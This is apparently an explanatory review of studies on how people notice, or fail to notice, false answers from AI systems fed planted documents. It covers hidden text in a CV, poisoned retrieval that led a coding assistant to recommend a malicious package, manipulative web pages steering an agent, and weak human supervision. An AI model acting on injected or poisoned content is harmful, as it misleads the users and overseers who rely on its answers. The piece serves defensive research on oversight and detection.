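The questions may also have misled people. If most web pages on a point of law are ambiguous, anyone researching it could become confident in the wrong answer without having seen GPT-4's. The ten people who worked without AI also got 27% of their answers wrong on average, though two of them scored higher than all 106 main participants and two scored below 60%. Comparing which questions each group got wrong would help separate the two explanations.

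The freelancers had a source that was largely independent of GPT-4's errors, and they spent far longer on it than a clerk would. This suggests that access to a reliable source may not be enough to catch errors when people have to find the relevant passage and interpret it themselves. Someone checking a planted document could face the same difficulty, and might also find copies of the false claim online.

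In a 2022 experiment, participants who talked to a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with fewer correct answers. They suspect that many participants answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. A person's own knowledge is an independent source, but it helps only with questions that the person can at least partly answer.

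### Trust in links that few people open

Citations can make people feel that they don't need to check an answer, even though they should make checking easier. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines, to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. They randomly assigned some participants to see results with reference links, some of which were valid and others broken, invalid or invented.

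The links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. People also clicked more and spent longer on results with links. However, across the AI search designs, people who trusted the results more spent less time evaluating them.

People seem to be more discerning when a link is obviously irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations linked either to relevant pages or to random pages from other participants' questions.

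Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised it no more than one did, so readers apparently did not treat extra links as extra evidence. Participants checked the citations for about 10% of answers (193 of 1,976). This overstates how many pages they read, because Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, as a check.

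This small check did help with random links. Participants who made it gave answers with random citations an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. A web address about football is obviously out of place beside an answer about tax. But a planted document would normally have a relevant title and text that supports the answer, so neither glancing at the address nor reading the document carefully would reveal the problem.

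These experiments changed the citations and kept the answers the same. They show that links can increase trust without good reason. They did not measure how often people would accept a false answer because its source agreed with it.

More informative notes can help people choose between answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of retrieval-based answers, one of which was objectively better. Participants chose the one they found more trustworthy, sometimes with a note about its sources, its factual support or how much relevant information it covered. The notes steered people towards the better answer, but clear writing and prior knowledge also influenced their choices. A note on factual support could still mislead the clerk, because the false memo fully supports the answer.

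### People supervising agents that read false content

An AI agent may read a false page and act on it before anyone sees it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the few studies that falsified an AI system's input. Each of its 303 participants used an agent for three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and searching the web. In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent used. For example, they hid text in a CV to change the ranking of candidates, and they altered a patient's questionnaire to skew a diagnosis.

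Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning that participants saw | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

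Far fewer people could explain what had gone wrong. Only 2.7% described the attack correctly when the notice appeared at the start, and 17.2% did so when they got the interrupting alert.

The percentages in the table are probably shares of tasks, not people, because 85 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack, about twice the overall rate of 14.1%. Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set fits the overall rate. If that set is correct, the groups were unbalanced, contrary to the paper's description, and the differences between warnings are less certain.

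The alert worked much better in some tasks than in others. It raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily people could verify the output. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the alert group had only about 20 people per task, so the 50% represents about ten people.

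Such an alert would probably help less in practice than it did in the study. The study's alert appeared when there was an attack to find, whereas a real detector would miss some attacks and flag some genuine content. Because every task contained an attack, the study cannot show how often the warnings would make people reject a sound answer. The warnings reassured some people who had missed the attack, and one participant said they "improved my overall sense of safety".

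In one task, which closely resembled the clerk's problem, the researchers planted false material in the collection that a coding assistant searched, and the assistant then recommended a malicious software package. None of the participants with technical expertise noticed anything unusual, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues conclude that experts can be more vulnerable because they judge the quality of the result and trust the process behind it. But across all tasks with the notice at the start, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks and others 9.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

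A much smaller experiment altered a chatbot's answers directly. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), 15 people believed they were testing a new chatbot for cybersecurity advice. They did not easily recognise that it had been compromised, especially when the topic was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle. The trial with physicians in Pakistan also altered the advice rather than the documents behind it.

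Web pages can mislead an agent without hidden instructions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 manipulative page designs, such as false claims that a product is about to sell out and pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on eight more by watching recordings. They could pause a recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

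Tang and colleagues report that supervised agents did better than people alone on 14 of the 16 designs, but their detailed results show an improvement on ten, a tie at 100% on four and a decline on two. Some of the improvement probably came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those five, Operator and its supervisor avoided the manipulation 25% to 82% of the time, compared with 20% to 45% for people alone.

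Participants reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised an agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several supervisors had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. A supervisor who checks only what the agent selected may therefore miss information elsewhere on the page that would expose a false claim.

A visible failure can make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The study tested faulty output, not falsified input. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions said these tests covered only basic functions.

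Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. According to Mitchell and colleagues, other research has found that experienced developers also assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between hidden defects before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, a single correct answer may be enough to make people relax. A planted document would not normally cause a visible failure to put people on guard.

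These studies leave a large gap in the comparison with aviation. Researchers have given pilots false signals in simulators while controlling which other instruments stayed correct. The closest equivalent for AI answers would be to give everyone the same planted document and only some people a sound source that contradicts it. The experiment would also need genuine documents, to measure how often people reject true answers. Li and colleagues falsified the input but did not vary the sound source in this way. Recchia and colleagues gave people a sound source but did not falsify the input.

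### Four possible checks

Someone who doubts a cited answer could search elsewhere, ask another model or find out where the document came from. These checks differ in how independent they are, and none of the studies here tested them with people who were shown planted documents.

| Check | Is it independent of the planted document? | Nearest test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search a separate collection | Yes, unless the attacker or a copy of the document has reached it | The freelancers' online research, with ordinary model errors |
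| Ask a second model that reads the same documents | No | GPT-4's research questions about its own answer |
| Ask a second model that reads different documents | Yes, if its documents come from separate sources | None |
| Look at a record of where the document came from | Yes, if the attacker cannot change the record | Notes about the sources of answers |

The most direct remedy is to check the answer against a separate collection of documents. The clerk could find the right period in the legal department's register, unless someone had copied the memo's figure into it. The wording of the clerk's search may matter too, because a search for "keep contracts three years" is more likely to find documents that repeat the false figure than a search for "how long to keep contracts". The freelancers had read GPT-4's answer before they began, so some may have searched for support for it.

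A second model that reads the same documents can catch a first model's misreading or invented citation, but a false memo among them could mislead both. Suppose a model that retrieves a planted claim repeats it 80% of the time. If two models read the same memo and err independently, both will repeat the claim 64% of the time. If the second model instead searches a separate collection that the attacker has reached in 5% of cases, both will repeat it about 3% of the time.

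The first figure may be too low, because wording that misleads one model is likely to mislead another. If the memo is about a company's private rules, neither model would have prior knowledge to check it against.

Software built to detect planted documents faces the same limit. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a checker that examines retrieved documents before the model answers. It missed some planted documents no matter how the researchers adjusted it, and detecting those required knowledge from outside the collection. It also raised suspicion about harmless questions when the search happened to return a planted document. Each run included only 15 poisoned samples, and the researchers made them with simple rules, so a more careful attacker might do better.

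The studies by Recchia and colleagues give some indirect evidence about second opinions. GPT-4's questions about its own answer did not help the freelancers, and experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to guide research productively. In the first study, arguments for both answers seemed to help when the model was wrong. A second model might therefore be more useful if it has to argue for a different answer than if it only reviews the first one. But if both models have only the planted memo, the second may have little evidence for a different answer.

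A second model with different documents could flag conflicts automatically, so the clerk would not have to remember to check. The clerk would still have to decide which answer was right. Genuine documents also conflict, for example when an old policy remains online, so many flags would be false alarms. Two collections that look separate may also have copied the same web page.

A record of origin would list who added a document, when and from where. If it showed that an unknown account had uploaded the memo last week, the clerk would have a reason to check the register. The record has to come from a system the attacker cannot edit, because a planted document can carry a false author and date. The record proves only where the document came from, so it would not expose a false memo from an authorised employee.

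Search software can use the same information before the model answers. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a method that multiplies each document's similarity score by a reliability score for its type of source. For example, an anonymous post with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45. An official policy with a similarity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.72 and rank above it. But if an attacker got the post's false text into the official files, the text would also get a reliability of 0.9, so it would score 0.81 and rank first. The evaluation covered only attacks in which the source type revealed a document's low credibility.

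People have tried tools that reveal more about sources, but for other purposes. The notes that Łajewska and Balog tested helped people choose the better of two answers. *RAGTrace* (2025) describes a tool for tracing how retrieved documents lead to an answer. Eleven people used it to diagnose and improve answers drawn from Wikipedia. Seven were experts in various research fields, and four were retrieval researchers, who would understand the tool's traces much better than most clerks.
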